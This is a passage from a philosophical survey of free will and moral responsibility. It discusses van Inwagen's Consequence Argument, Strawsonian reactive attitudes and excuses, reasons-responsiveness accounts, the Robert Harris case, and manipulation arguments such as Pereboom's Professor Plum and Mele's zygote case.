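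To refute the argument, a Frankfurt case would need "You should stay at home" to be the right answer even though Henry is unable to stay. Van Inwagen denies that the story with Nellie is such a case. If Appiah knew all about her, he would know that Henry was unable to stay and could not rightly advise him to stay. It doesn't follow that Appiah should tell him to go, since there may be no right answer. So the right advice must still be something the person is able to do, and if nobody has ever been able to do otherwise, nothing has ever been anyone's fault.

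This reply protects the premise but leaves in place the judgment that made Frankfurt's case persuasive. Henry left the cat to starve for his own reasons and Nellie never touched him, so most people will blame him just as much in either story. The argument can allow this in van Inwagen's version, because Nellie would act only after Henry decided to stay. He was therefore able to make that decision, and he should have. For the case to conflict with the argument, Nellie would have to prevent the decision itself, and then critics can ask how she would know it was coming.

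Suppose someone overcame that problem and described a life in which a Nellie stood guard over every decision but never had to act. Van Inwagen would have to say that nothing that person did was ever their fault. Frankfurt's supporters would find this incredible and conclude that people can be at fault for what they could not avoid, or that we can truly say what someone should have done even when it would have been useless as advice. The argument does not settle which side is right, but it shows how much we would lose if we lacked the ability to do otherwise. A sceptic like Pereboom gives up basic desert but still thinks a friend can hold you to account over the charity tin. If van Inwagen is right and you have never been able to do otherwise, your friend can't even truthfully say that you should have given the money.

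### Determinism and the independence claim

A sound Direct Argument would refute the "responsible either way" form of the independence claim on its own. A sound Consequence Argument would also need the principle of alternative possibilities or, for blame, van Inwagen's premises about fault and advice. In either case, our moral responsibility would depend on determinism being false, which is the dependence Fischer wants to avoid.

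The deductive arguments would not affect the claim that nobody is responsible whether or not determinism is true, because to get past its first line each proof needs the assumption that the past and the laws entail what you do. Galen Strawson can accept that nobody is responsible in a deterministic world, because he thinks that nobody is ultimately responsible in any world. The transfer rules don't prove his view either. Rule B applies only if nobody is responsible for the link between the earlier facts and the act. If your character left it open whether you would buy the cake, a libertarian can say that you are responsible for the fact that your character led you to buy it, though some philosophers have used the same kind of rule to argue against responsibility for undetermined choices too.

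People can accept that an argument is valid and still doubt one of its premises. Someone who is surer that a thief is to blame than that Rule B holds for every informed choice can reasonably give up Rule B. Van Inwagen is ready to become a compatibilist if science ever establishes determinism, because he would give up one of his own premises before he gave up the belief that people are morally responsible.

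## What excuses and blame in ordinary life show

Van Inwagen is firmly confident that people are morally responsible. P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that such confidence comes from the way people respond when others hurt or help them and does not depend on a theory about causes. He thought a close look at those responses would show that determinism does not threaten them.

Strawson began with a quarrel between "optimists" and "pessimists" about determinism. Optimists defend blame and punishment as socially useful ways of influencing behaviour, which they would be even if determinism were true. Pessimists reply that people must really deserve their punishment, and that nobody could if determinism were true. Strawson agreed that the optimists had left something out, but he thought that ordinary human feelings supply it, without needing to claim that determinism is false.

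If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he slipped while trying to help you or did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt far more. Similarly, you feel grateful to someone who meant to do you good, and not to someone whose plans happened to benefit you. Strawson calls these feelings reactive attitudes. They respond to the quality of a person's will, meaning the goodwill, ill will or indifference that the act expresses. Indignation is resentment on someone else's behalf, and guilt is the response to one's own conduct.

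All of them rest on a demand that people show one another reasonable regard. The woman with the charity tin may feel a little indignant on behalf of the hungry if you shrug and walk past. If she learns that you gave her colleague fifty pounds that morning, she no longer has a reason to feel that way.

### Excuses and exemptions

Some pleas, such as "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "It was the only way", soften resentment by changing how we see the injury. Philosophers call these excuses. They show that the act did not express the ill will it seemed to, and we go on expecting regard from the person as before.

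Other pleas, such as that he is only a child, suffers from delusions or acted under hypnosis, change how we see the person. These exemptions lead us to suspend the demand itself. We then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude and treat the person as someone to manage, cure or train. We may pity or fear him, but we can't really quarrel with him.

Strawson argued that believing in determinism would not oblige us to take the objective attitude to everyone. He thought human beings could not sustain that attitude, because it would end friendship and love between adults as we know them. He also argued that when we do take it to someone, it is never because we think the past settled what he did. Determinism does not imply that nobody knows what they are doing, or that everybody lives in a fantasy.

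We gradually come to hold children responsible as they grow up, and P. F. Strawson found it "grotesque" to suppose that their behaviour passes, patch by patch, from being determined to being undetermined. Psychoanalysts likewise speak of restoring a patient's freedom, and they mean that the patient will act from conscious purposes, not that there will be gaps in the chain of causes. These examples make it very hard to believe that we excuse people because their behaviour is determined.

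### Does any plea spread to everyone?

Many incompatibilists think that ordinary excuses support their view. They argue that we excuse people who couldn't help what they did, and that if determinism is true, nobody can ever help what they do. R. Jay Wallace examined this argument in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994) by asking why each accepted excuse works, and then whether determinism would make the same reason apply to everybody.

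Wallace argues that excuses show that the person did not really choose to do wrong, while exemptions show that the person lacks the powers of reflective self-control, which are the abilities to grasp moral reasons and to govern one's conduct by them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he starts from norms of fairness in holding people responsible, not from the fact that we have these practices. It would be unfair to blame someone who did nothing wrong, or someone who could not understand or meet moral demands.

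| Plea | Why it works, on Wallace's approach | Would determinism make this true of everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The person did not choose to do the harm | No; people would still do many things on purpose |
| Ignorance | The person did not know that the act would do harm | No; people would often know exactly what they were doing |
| Physical force | Somebody else moved the person's body | No; walking would still differ from being pushed |
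| Threat or emergency | The person chose the act, but it was a reasonable thing to do in that situation | No; most choices would still involve no gun and no fire |
| Madness or early childhood | The person cannot grasp moral reasons or act on them | No; most adults would still have these abilities |

Strawson's own list of excuses includes a harder case, "He couldn't help it." John Martin Fischer objected in 2014 that this phrase seems to excuse people because they had no alternative. If so, the Consequence Argument applies again, and determinism might excuse everyone after all. *Taking the Straight Path* (De Mesel, 2022) reports how Strawson handled this issue in his later work. Strawson thought that when we say someone could easily have helped, we mean that nothing like a lack of strength or money stood in his way, not that no natural cause of any kind did. If somebody then says that it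 wasn't in the man's nature to help, we are likely to blame him more.

The excuse in this example, "It wasn't in his nature," is the closest everyday equivalent of the opening premise of Galen Strawson's Basic Argument, that people act as they do because of the way they are. It fails as an excuse, so ordinary practice does not seem to apply the argument's self-creation requirement, at least when we judge someone for a particular act.

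### The argument that Strawson withdrew

In 1995 the philosopher Rajendra Prasad found a flaw in P. F. Strawson's reasoning. As Prasad restated it, the argument was that certain pleas make resentment inappropriate, that determinism does not make any of these pleas true of everyone, and that determinism therefore does not make resentment inappropriate. This is invalid, because determinism could itself be another plea that makes resentment inappropriate. The argument becomes valid if we add that *only* the listed pleas can do so, but that assumes what is in dispute.

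Strawson replied that Prasad had shown this "conclusively". As far as De Mesel can tell, this is the only place where Strawson took back an argument from the 1962 lecture.

Wallace's test faces the same objection if we read it as a proof, but it is stronger as a search for the best explanation. If wrongdoing and capacity explain every plea we accept, incompatibilists can't claim that our excuses already commit us to their view. They need an independent argument, such as the Direct Argument.

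People do not ordinarily offer determinism as an excuse, but this is weaker evidence for compatibilism than it looks. An excuse works by showing that an act differs from the normal case. Determinism, if true, applies to every act, so we should expect people not to offer it as an excuse even if it does mean that nobody deserves blame.

After giving up the argument, Strawson set out directly what responsibility requires. The agent must not have acted under overwhelming compulsion, and must have had the resources and the opportunity to act otherwise. Ideally, the agent also knew what he was doing, was aware of other possibilities, and chose in the light of his own beliefs, attitudes and preferences. Strawson thought none of this required determinism to be false, and said he was content if he had "dwindled into a mere compatibilist", in the company of Hume.

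He compared these conditions with the thesis "Every event has a cause", which is weaker than determinism. His list also includes the ability to do otherwise, so his view is again open to the Consequence Argument, as De Mesel acknowledges.

De Mesel thinks that the feelings Strawson described in 1962 still matter because they explain why we have the concept of responsibility. On his view, we have it because we care about the quality of other people's wills. If so, a condition matters to responsibility only if it matters to quality of will, and an incompatibilist would have to claim that nobody in a deterministic world acts from malice or kindness. That is hard to believe, since contempt is still contempt whatever caused it. But a sceptic like Pereboom can agree that people in a deterministic world show contempt. He doubts that they thereby deserve to suffer for it, and the fact that we care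 about contempt does not settle whether they do.

### What responsible people can do

If practice separates responsible people from others by their capacities, we need an account of those capacities. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt offered one based on the structure of a person's desires. First-order desires are desires to do things, such as buying the cake or giving to the collector. Second-order desires are desires about desires. Frankfurt called some of these second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act.

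He compared two drug addicts who both have an irresistible desire for the drug and also a desire not to take it. One wishes the craving would not win, and when it does, she takes the drug, but not of her own free will. The other is glad to be moved by the craving and takes the drug of her own free will, even though she could not have refrained. On this account, you bought the cake of your own free will if you were moved by the wish to please your friends and wanted to be moved by it.

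Frankfurt's account does not depend on whether the past determined your desires, but it has trouble explaining why your second-order desires should count as your own. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that people can be at odds with these desires too, so the same problem arises one level up. The account also excuses too many people. A greedy man who buys the cake while wishing he were less greedy does not have the will he wants, but most of us would still blame him.

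In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Mark Ravizza start from responsiveness to reasons. They distinguish regulative control, which includes the power to do something else, from guidance control, which depends on how you actually came to act. They hold that only guidance control is necessary for responsibility. It requires that the mechanism, or process, that actually produced the act be your own and be moderately responsive to reasons.

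Take the cake again. The mechanism was your ordinary practical reasoning. To find out whether it was moderately responsive, we keep that way of reasoning and change the reasons:

1. Suppose a friend had rung to say that someone else had already bought a cake, or the collector had told you that ten pounds would feed a family that night. Would you have recognised these as reasons to keep your money or give it away? You need to recognise a range of reasons, some of them moral, and in an intelligible pattern. If a family's dinner outweighs the cake, for example, two families' dinners should too.
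2. Would you have acted on at least one such reason? You would surely have kept your money if the party had been cancelled. Fischer and Ravizza ask for no more than this, because they think that a mechanism that can react to one good reason to do otherwise can react to any.
3. Is the mechanism yours? It is if, while growing up, you came to see that your choices make a difference in the world and that other people can fairly praise or blame you for them.

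You meet all the conditions, so you are responsible for buying the cake. If a hypnotist had planted a command to buy it, you would have bought it whatever your friend or the collector said, and you would not be responsible.

Because they focus on the mechanism, Fischer and Ravizza can also accept Frankfurt's case of the idle intervener. With Black ready to intervene, you could not have avoided buying the cake, but the reasoning that actually led you to buy it would have responded to other reasons if he had not been there.

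The test doesn't require that you could have given the money with exactly the same past and laws of nature. Fischer therefore calls his view semicompatibilism, meaning that responsibility is compatible with determinism whether or not the freedom to do otherwise is.

The weak point is the claim that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. Alfred Mele imagines an agoraphobic man who would leave his house if it were on fire but could not leave it for his daughter's wedding. He seems to pass the test, though few people would blame him for missing the wedding. An incompatibilist can raise a similar worry about you. Your reasoning would have responded to a cancelled party, but you faced a collector with a tin, and if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature ruled out your responding to her. Fischer can answer that people do not lose a capacity whenever they fail to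 use it. The test leaves open whether that is enough for basic desert.

Susan Wolf thinks that blame requires the ability to do otherwise but praise does not. A woman so good that she could not have left a drowning child in the water deserves no less praise for saving the child. But it would be unreasonable to blame someone who could not see or act on the right reasons. Wolf argues that determinism about physical events does not settle whether psychological events are determined, so a person may be able to do otherwise even if physics is deterministic.

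### Robert Harris

The best-known real case in this literature comes from Gary Watson's *La responsabilité et les limites du mal* (2012), the French version of his 1987 essay. Watson develops P. F. Strawson's account by treating resentment as a way of addressing a demand to somebody who can understand it. This explains why we exempt small children, who can't yet fully grasp the demand, even though scolding them often works.

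Watson saw a paradox in the view that we can hold people responsible only if they could take part in moral conversation with us. Someone who rejects morality completely may be unable to do so, and their extreme evil would then excuse them.

He illustrates the problem with a newspaper's account of Robert Harris. On 5 July 1978, in San Diego, Harris and his younger brother wanted a car for a bank robbery. They took one from two sixteen-year-olds, John Mayeski and Michael Baker, who were eating lunch in it. Harris promised not to hurt them, let them start to walk away, and shot them both dead. About fifteen minutes later he ate what was left of their hamburgers. He laughed at his brother for feeling sick, and suggested it would be funny to dress up as policemen and break the news to the boys' parents. Even his fellow prisoners on death row planned a party for the day of his execution.

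Most readers feel no doubt at this point that Harris deserves blame. Craig Agule's *Being Sympathetic to Bad-History Wrongdoers* draws on court records and the press to describe his early life. Harris was born months early, after his drunken father attacked his mother. His father beat him with a bamboo cane, and would load a gun and tell him to run. When Harris was fourteen, his mother abandoned him and took the other children with her. He spent most of his early teens in youth institutions and prisons, where he was raped several times, and he twice tried to kill himself.

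Watson reported feeling ambivalent about all this, and others have felt the same. Pete Wilson, the governor of California, refused clemency but spoke of his great compassion for "Robert Harris the child". Why does learning about Harris's childhood change our response when it doesn't change the facts about the murders?

One explanation is that the abuse damaged abilities Harris needed as an adult. At his sentencing, a psychiatrist diagnosed antisocial personality disorder and traced it to his mistreatment, and doctors later offered evidence of brain damage. But Harris planned a robbery, lied to his victims and tried to avoid capture, which suggests that he could follow reasons and knew how other people would judge him. Fischer and Ravizza can say instead that he never had the moral education that ordinarily leads people to see themselves as fair targets of blame, so the mechanism behind his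 acts was not fully his own. Neither explanation applies to people with ordinary childhoods.

Pereboom holds that Harris's history, not Harris himself, was the ultimate source of the murders, and that our histories are likewise the ultimate source of what the rest of us do, though this is less obvious.

Agule thinks the case reveals little about responsibility. On his view, Harris may be fully blameworthy and also deserve sympathy, and we feel discomfort because blame and sympathy incline us to treat him in opposite ways. He points out that each of the other explanations implies a single verdict once we know the facts and the right theory. Yet the discomfort seems to persist even in people who have decided that Harris is to blame.

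We can test Pereboom's explanation against ordinary reactions. If we soften towards Harris because his character came from causes outside him, we should soften just as much towards a murderer from a loving home, since his character also came from causes outside him, but we don't. This suggests that we respond to suffering and damage, not to causation as such. Pereboom can reply that a loving home hides the causes, whereas abuse makes them obvious. That is possible, but then the reactions no longer favour his explanation over the others.

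Harris's story may also lead us to think that we could have become like him. *Responsibility and the limits of good and evil* (2018) argues that such thoughts compromise our standing to blame an evildoer. But a man may deserve blame even if I have no standing to blame him, as when we are both thieves. So the thought that we could have become like Harris does not settle what he deserves either.

Although sympathetic to Strawson's approach, Watson conceded that our reactive attitudes do not clearly support compatibilism, since they sometimes respond to thoughts that point towards scepticism. Compatibilists therefore cannot rely on the way we excuse accidents while ignoring the way we respond to Harris's childhood.

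### What people do and what people deserve

Galen Strawson accepts much of what his father says about human feelings. In *Freedom and Belief*, he argues that our commitment to these feelings shows how hard it would be to stop treating people as responsible, but gives us no reason to think they are. He adds that the feelings themselves involve the belief he rejects, because someone who bitterly resents an injury takes the offender to be truly responsible, in a sense that no compatibilist account can capture.

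His father had foreseen the objection that he was describing what we do, when the question is what it would be rational to do. He answered that the framework of human attitudes comes with human society and neither needs nor permits an outside justification. He compared it with induction, or drawing conclusions about the future from past experience. Nobody chose to reason this way and nobody could stop, but we can still criticise particular inferences. He added that if we could choose whether to keep the reactive attitudes, we should weigh the gains and losses to human life, and that the truth of determinism would make no difference to the choice.

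Strawson's remark about gains and losses does not help show that people deserve the way they are treated, because a practice could enrich our lives and still treat people as deserving what they don't. He had criticised the optimists for defending punishment by its usefulness, and here he defends the whole system of attitudes in a similar way, though with a richer idea of what is useful.

The comparison with induction is better, but as De Mesel explains, Paul Russell found a limit to it. Some pessimists ask what justifies our being prone to resentment, and Strawson can reply that this is simply how human beings are. Others claim that if determinism is true, each *instance* of resentment is unjustified, because a condition for justified resentment is never met. Appealing to human nature doesn't answer them, just as our natural tendency to fear wouldn't keep every fear from being mistaken if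 nothing were dangerous.

So the dispute between father and son depends on whether the practice of blaming includes a condition that nobody meets. The way we judge particular acts suggests that it doesn't. We ask whether the thief knew the money was not his and whether somebody threatened him, but not whether he chose to be greedy. But when people reflect on the practice as a whole, some feel, as Galen Strawson's students and Kant did, that nobody can deserve blame without being responsible for their own character.

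In a 1980 passage quoted by Russell, P. F. Strawson asks whether we should draw our ordinary concepts only from their use, or also from "the reflective accretions, however confused", that gather around them. If only use counts, the evidence from practice goes against the self-creation requirement, but if reflection counts too, the evidence is mixed.

By 1998 P. F. Strawson thought that ultimate responsibility was "neither here nor there", because people are good at judging whether the ordinary conditions of responsibility hold. They are, and this is strong evidence that the distinction between responsible and exempt people is real and would survive if determinism were true. But being able to draw a distinction well doesn't show what follows from it. People are also good at telling who has broken the rules of etiquette, and we can still ask whether the offender deserves to suffer. If deserving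 blame just means meeting the standards we apply when we blame carefully, then Strawson has answered his son Galen. If desert is something separate that those standards are meant to track, they could be wrong about it, even if nobody could live without them.

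## Thought experiments about manipulated agents

Learning how Robert Harris grew up changes the way people feel about him, but his childhood affected him in so many ways that it is hard to say what they are responding to. Thought experiments can separate these influences. We imagine a person with ordinary abilities, keep his psychology the same at the moment he acts, and vary only how he came to have it. If our verdict changes with the history, the history seems to matter, and if it doesn't, we can look for something that all the versions share.

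Incompatibilists have built an argument on this method. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, set out its usual form, which comes to this:

1. A person who acts because of a certain kind of manipulation is not responsible for the act.
2. Nothing that matters to responsibility distinguishes this person from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
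3. So no ordinary person in a deterministic world is responsible for what they do.

The argument is a problem for compatibilists because the manipulated person meets their conditions for responsibility. He acts on desires he wants to act on, and his reasoning is responsive to reasons. If he still isn't responsible, those conditions are not enough.

### Four versions of Professor Plum

Pereboom's version is the best known. In it, Professor Plum decides to kill White for selfish reasons, and no irresistible desire drives him to it. Pereboom describes four ways this could come about.

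1. Neuroscientists can alter the state of Plum's brain remotely. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that this will lead him to decide to kill. He would not have killed White without their intervention.
2. The neuroscientists act only at the beginning of Plum's life. They program him to reason egoistically much of the time, intending that he will decide to kill White when he reaches his present circumstances.
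3. There are no neuroscientists. Plum grows up in an egoistic community, which trains him from early childhood into the same habits of reasoning.
4. Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. The past and the laws of nature give him the same habits and lead him to the same decision.

Pereboom asks compatibilists to find a difference between two neighbouring cases that would make Plum responsible in one but not the other. It seems irrelevant whether the neuroscientists act on the day of the murder or in Plum's infancy, and whether a program or a community gives him his habits. So if he isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button, he isn't responsible in the ordinary deterministic world either.

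Pereboom also draws a stronger conclusion than the usual argument does. He says the best explanation of why Plum is never responsible is that factors beyond his control determine his decision. This claim about what undermines Plum's responsibility needs its own defence.

In an older version of the button case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, electronic stimulation of the brain produced every decision moment by moment. It is doubtful whether someone in that condition acts at all. Demetriou (2010) attacked the argument in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*. Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, reports that Pereboom weakened it significantly in response, but thinks he didn't need to. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, still argues that direct manipulation stops Plum from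 exercising intentional agency, because his act comes about in the wrong way, through other people's activity. If Buckareff is right, Plum is excused for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary people in a deterministic world.

### Diana and Ernie

Alfred Mele's best-known case avoids this problem, because nobody interferes with the person once he exists. Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She deduces from the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe that a zygote with a particular constitution, placed in a woman called Mary, will develop into a man who brings the event about. She creates the zygote in Mary and does nothing more. The man, Ernie, grows up with excellent self-control. Thirty years later he deliberates rationally, judges that a certain act is best, and does it, just as Diana planned.

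Suppose you are Ernie, and Diana assembled your zygote so that you would buy the cake. Many people think you would then not be responsible for walking past the charity tin. Now suppose that blind natural causes put the same atoms together in the same way. Your life would go exactly as before, including your thoughts on the steps of the shop. It is hard to see why you would be responsible for buying the cake in this case if you weren't in the first.

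Mele says he doesn't have the intuition that Ernie is not responsible, but he thinks the argument is a significant part of what keeps him from accepting compatibilism.

### Holding the victim responsible

Some compatibilists reply that the manipulated person is responsible. Philosophers call this the hard-line reply, and Frankfurt gives its most uncompromising version. He thinks that someone who receives a whole new character from a manipulator is responsible for what he does with it. Circumstances we don't control shape all of us, Frankfurt argues, and it makes no difference whether they are natural forces or somebody's design.

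Coates (2007), in *Manipulation and Hard Compatibilism*, points out that "manipulation" covers very different cases. Someone who clucks like a chicken under hypnosis is not responsible for it. But if a gangster offers a desperate young man $2,500 to kill somebody, knowing that the money will be enough, most of us will blame the young man. Coates also imagines a neurosurgeon, Jones, who implants a chip that makes Smith want to murder everyone he sees in a green shirt, and makes him want to act on this desire. On St Patrick's Day, Smith kills everyone in his favourite pub. Coates suggests that Jones and Smith may both be fully to blame, though many people would excuse Smith as Jones's puppet. He quotes Frankfurt's remark that there is "no paradox" in a manipulator creating a morally free agent.

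This suggests that the cases may mislead us because we see that Diana is to blame for what Ernie does and wrongly conclude that he isn't. We can test this by changing or removing the manipulator. Mele supposes that Diana is mad and so not responsible for anything. De Marco and Cyr describe a case with no manipulator, in which an electromagnetic storm passes over the house of Natalie, one of the kindest people alive, and leaves her with a killer's values. She wakes up, deliberates, and kills her neighbour. If Natalie seems blameless, it can't be because we are blaming a manipulator instead.

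Michael McKenna, who has long debated Pereboom in papers including *Resisting the manipulation argument* (2014), reverses the argument. He starts with the ordinary deterministic world, where he thinks an open-minded person should be undecided about whether Plum is responsible. If there is no relevant difference between neighbouring cases, that person should also be undecided about Plum when the neuroscientists press the button. The no-difference premise can therefore be used to argue in either direction.

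But someone who is undecided about ordinary determinism and sure that the button excuses Plum has more reason to conclude that ordinary determinism excuses people too than to become undecided about the button. McKenna therefore needs to weaken confidence that the button excuses Plum. He points to real people, such as some new parents and religious converts, whose values change radically without their foreseeing or controlling it, and whom we still hold responsible. These examples help his case, although such people can usually reflect on the change as it happens, which Natalie could not do in her sleep.

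A milder reply is that manipulation only reduces blame. Montminy and Tinney argue that Plum is less blameworthy than an ordinary murderer because the button makes it harder for him to do the right thing. Patrick Todd argued in 2011 that incompatibilists need only this concession. If Ernie is even slightly less blameworthy because of how he came about, and there is no relevant difference between him and us, then determinism would make everyone less blameworthy. Todd takes this to refute compatibilism, while Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney reply that a compatibilist can accept that determinism reduces blame. They are right if compatibilism is only the claim that people could be responsible in a deterministic world. But a compatibilist who accepts this can no longer hold that determinism makes no difference to what people deserve.

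### Looking for a difference

Other compatibilists, who give the soft-line reply, agree that the victim is not responsible but say that he differs from ordinary people in a way that affects responsibility. One version uses another pair of Mele's characters, Chuck and Sally. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was young but felt some reluctance about it, so he deliberately hardened himself, and he now kills people for pleasure. Sally was as gentle as Natalie until a team of psychologists replaced her values with Chuck's while she slept. The next day she kills a neighbour. Chuck and Sally act on the same values, but most people blame only Chuck.

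Compatibilists who think that history matters, such as Fischer, can explain why Chuck is responsible and Sally isn't. Chuck's values came from the exercise of his own capacities, while the psychologists bypassed Sally's. The explanation also covers Natalie, since the storm bypassed her capacities too. But it doesn't cover Ernie, because Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass. Another explanation is that victims are excused because somebody else planned what they would do. This covers Ernie and Sally, but not Natalie, because nobody planned what she would do after the storm.

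De Marco and Cyr note that compatibilists often give different replies to different cases. One could excuse Sally and Natalie because something bypassed their capacities, and hold Ernie responsible because nothing bypassed his. I think this is the most plausible package for a compatibilist who doesn't want to follow Frankfurt all the way, 

because people's verdicts about Ernie are less firm than their verdicts about Sally. Its opponents worry that any difference a compatibilist finds will apply only to the cases invented so far, and that somebody will invent another case without it.

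Stephen Kearns asks what role the manipulation plays in the argument. If the manipulation excuses Plum, he differs from ordinary people and the argument fails. If it doesn't, the argument should work just as well without it, but Kearns describes people whose acts are determined without manipulation, and they don't strike us as blameless. Kadri Vihvelin raises a similar problem about our intuition that the victim is merely somebody's tool. If the intuition is right, being a tool is a relevant difference between the victim and ordinary people. If it is wrong, it doesn't support the argument.

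An incompatibilist can answer that a strange example like Diana's may help us notice the causes of a person's character, which we rarely think about in ordinary life. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle which feature of the example we are noticing.

### Why isn't Diana worried?

In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Todd uses Diana to attack the claim that people in a deterministic world can do otherwise. In his version, she wants Ernie to lie, but she also wants it to be up to him whether he lies. She arranges for him to be torn between good reasons on both sides. Thirty years later, while Ernie is deliberating, we ask Diana whether she is worried that he will tell the truth. She replies that he is free to do so, but that she is certain he won't, because she has put in place causes that determine him to lie.

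Todd finds this reply absurd. If it were really up to Ernie whether to tell the truth, Diana would be taking a risk and ought to be nervous. Todd treats her calm as a sign that Ernie was never free to tell the truth, not as something that takes away his freedom. If she forgot what she had done and began to worry, Ernie would be no freer than before.

We are often sure what people will do without thinking them unfree, as when a man knows that his partner of twenty-five years will order vanilla ice cream. Todd answers that the man knows this from her settled preferences, whereas Ernie has no settled preference between lying and telling the truth. He also sets aside the case of a God who can simply see the future, since God's knowledge would then come from what Ernie does.

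The story shows how odd it sounds to combine freedom with a guaranteed outcome. But a compatibilist who follows David Lewis already says that Ernie is able to do something he is certain not to do, and will see no reason why Diana's certainty should change that. Fischer can accept Todd's conclusion because he doesn't think responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise.

### Could there be a Diana?

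Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, object that nobody in a universe like ours could know what Diana knows, even if determinism is true, because information can't travel faster than light. Suppose you line up 5,000 dominoes so that the last one will switch on a "Happy New Year" sign exactly 500 seconds after you push the first. Just as you push it, a flare leaves the sun. Its radiation takes about 500 seconds to arrive and disables the switch just before the last domino falls. You could not have known about the flare when you pushed the first domino, even if you knew everything that could have affected you by then.

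An event's backward light cone is the region of space and time from which something could have affected it. The flare is in the backward light cone of the sign's failure, but not of your push. The problem is much bigger over thirty years. A civilisation thirty light-years away might send us a message just as Diana creates the zygote, and Ernie might stay at home to watch the news instead of doing what she planned. Deery and Nahmias conclude that the argument shows at most that determinism threatens free will in worlds whose laws differ from ours.

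They consider several ways to defend the Diana example. If she merely hopes that Ernie will act as she wants and gets lucky, she no longer controls what he does, and they think few people will excuse him. If she is outside the universe, defenders of the example have to explain how she can act on it. If she created the whole universe with Ernie's act in mind, she is a designing deity, and any threat to Ernie's responsibility might come from her design and not from determinism.

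This is a serious problem for Todd. If nobody in our universe could be certain what Ernie will do, Diana should be nervous even if determinism is true, and her calm isn't evidence of anything. It is less of a problem for Pereboom's button case, because the neuroscientists need to predict only what will happen in the next few moments. Deery and Nahmias accept that some predictions over such short periods could succeed.

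It is also unclear why Diana has to live in our universe. Suppose Ernie is not responsible in a deterministic world where information travels instantly. It would be strange if you were responsible in this one just because light takes time to reach you. Deery and Nahmias can answer that we excuse Ernie because Diana could choose among many outcomes and secure the one she wanted, which no ordinary cause can do. But then the relevant difference is her control, and this is the soft-line reply again, which excuses people because someone manipulated them. Whether that reply succeeds does not depend on a limit to the speed of information.

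### What the verdict does not explain

Mickelson (2019), in *Free Will, Self-Creation, and the Paradox of Moral Luck*, asks what would follow if the argument worked. Mickelson, who published the 2010 reply to Pereboom under the name Demetriou, separates two claims that philosophers usually run together:

- No one in a deterministic world is responsible.
- Determinism is what prevents people in a deterministic world from being responsible.

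Ultimate responsibility could be incompatible with determinism without determinism being what prevents it. No world contains both a round square and a kitten, but kittens don't prevent round squares from existing. Round squares are impossible, so they can't coexist with anything. If ultimate responsibility is also impossible, it can't coexist with determinism or indeterminism. Impossibilism therefore implies that nobody in a deterministic world is ultimately responsible, but it gives no reason to think that determinism is why.

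Mickelson had already applied the distinction to Ernie in *The Zygote Argument is Invalid*. Mele's original argument concluded that determinism "precludes" free action and moral responsibility. But its premises were only that Ernie is not responsible and that ordinary people in a deterministic world do not differ from him in any relevant way. Neither premise identifies what makes Ernie unfree. Mele later concluded, more cautiously, that no human being who develops from a normal zygote in a deterministic world is responsible for anything. Defending the stronger conclusion requires showing that determinism best explains why Ernie is not free or responsible.

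### Vik in three worlds

Mickelson suggests testing explanations as an experimenter would, by changing one factor and keeping everything else the same. Neuroscientists can secretly produce any mental state they like in a man called Vik. One day they start a process of reasoning in him that ends with his deliberately killing his best friend. Suppose we agree that he isn't responsible. We then keep the story and change only how his world unfolds:

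1. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws settle each thing that happens.
2. In a probabilistic world, they give each possible outcome a certain chance but don't settle which one occurs.
3. In a lawless world, nothing that happens causes anything else, and events follow one another at random.

If Vik became responsible when we moved him out of the deterministic world, we would have reason to think that determinism was part of why he hadn't been responsible before. But if he is never responsible, we should look for the explanation in something that stays the same across the cases. Mickelson sums this up by saying that determinism isn't what "hurts" Vik if indeterminism doesn't "help" him.

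*The Zygote Argument is Invalid* holds that constitutive luck is the most plausible explanation. Vik did not create his own mental make-up in any of the three worlds, because nobody can make themselves from nothing. The laws of nature play no part in this. On this view, determinism only makes the real problem easier to see, by letting us trace Ernie's act back to Diana. The paper compares determinism to a bottle that preserves poison.

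If she is right, the examples that incompatibilists designed to show that determinism matters instead support the version of the independence claim on which nobody is responsible, whether or not determinism is true. Compatibilists would be right that determinism does not take away anyone's responsibility, but only because nobody would be responsible even if determinism were false. Neil Levy, who holds a view of this kind, calls himself a "disappointed compatibilist".

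### Pereboom and Galen Strawson

Mickelson's distinction shows how much the two best-known sceptics, Pereboom and Galen Strawson, differ. Both think the problem is that people are not the sources of their acts in the way that basic desert requires, but they disagree about why.

| Kind of world | Pereboom | Galen Strawson |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Nobody is responsible, because factors beyond their control determine what they do | Nobody is ultimately responsible, because nobody creates their own mental make-up |
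| Indeterministic, without agent causation | Nobody is responsible, because chance gives people no further control | Nobody is ultimately responsible, for the same reason |
| Indeterministic, with agent causation | People could be responsible | Nobody is ultimately responsible, for the same reason |

Strawson thinks determinism makes no difference to moral responsibility anywhere in the table, whereas Pereboom thinks it rules out responsibility in a deterministic world. Both conclude that we are not morally responsible, and they would still agree whatever physicists discovered about determinism, unless we turned out to be agent causes.

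Mickelson thinks that Pereboom's position is unstable. In the abstract of *The Problem of Free Will and Determinism* (2019), Mickelson claims that only a narrow group of libertarians can consistently say that deterministic laws undermine free will because they are deterministic. These libertarians can say so because they think the right kind of indeterminism would make people free, but Pereboom rejects their accounts of how it could. Mickelson develops the objection in the book *Hard Times for Hard Incompatibilism*, arguing that nobody can defend either of the two central explanatory claims of Pereboom's view without undermining the other.

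Pereboom allows that agent causation would help, so he can reply that determinism rules out agent causes of the right kind. Mickelson answers by taking him to require a person who can override the laws of nature. Ordinary human beings can't do this whether or not the laws are deterministic, so on her view the obstacle is human nature, not determinism. Pereboom can question this reading, because where the laws leave several outcomes open, a person who settled which one occurred would not have to override them.

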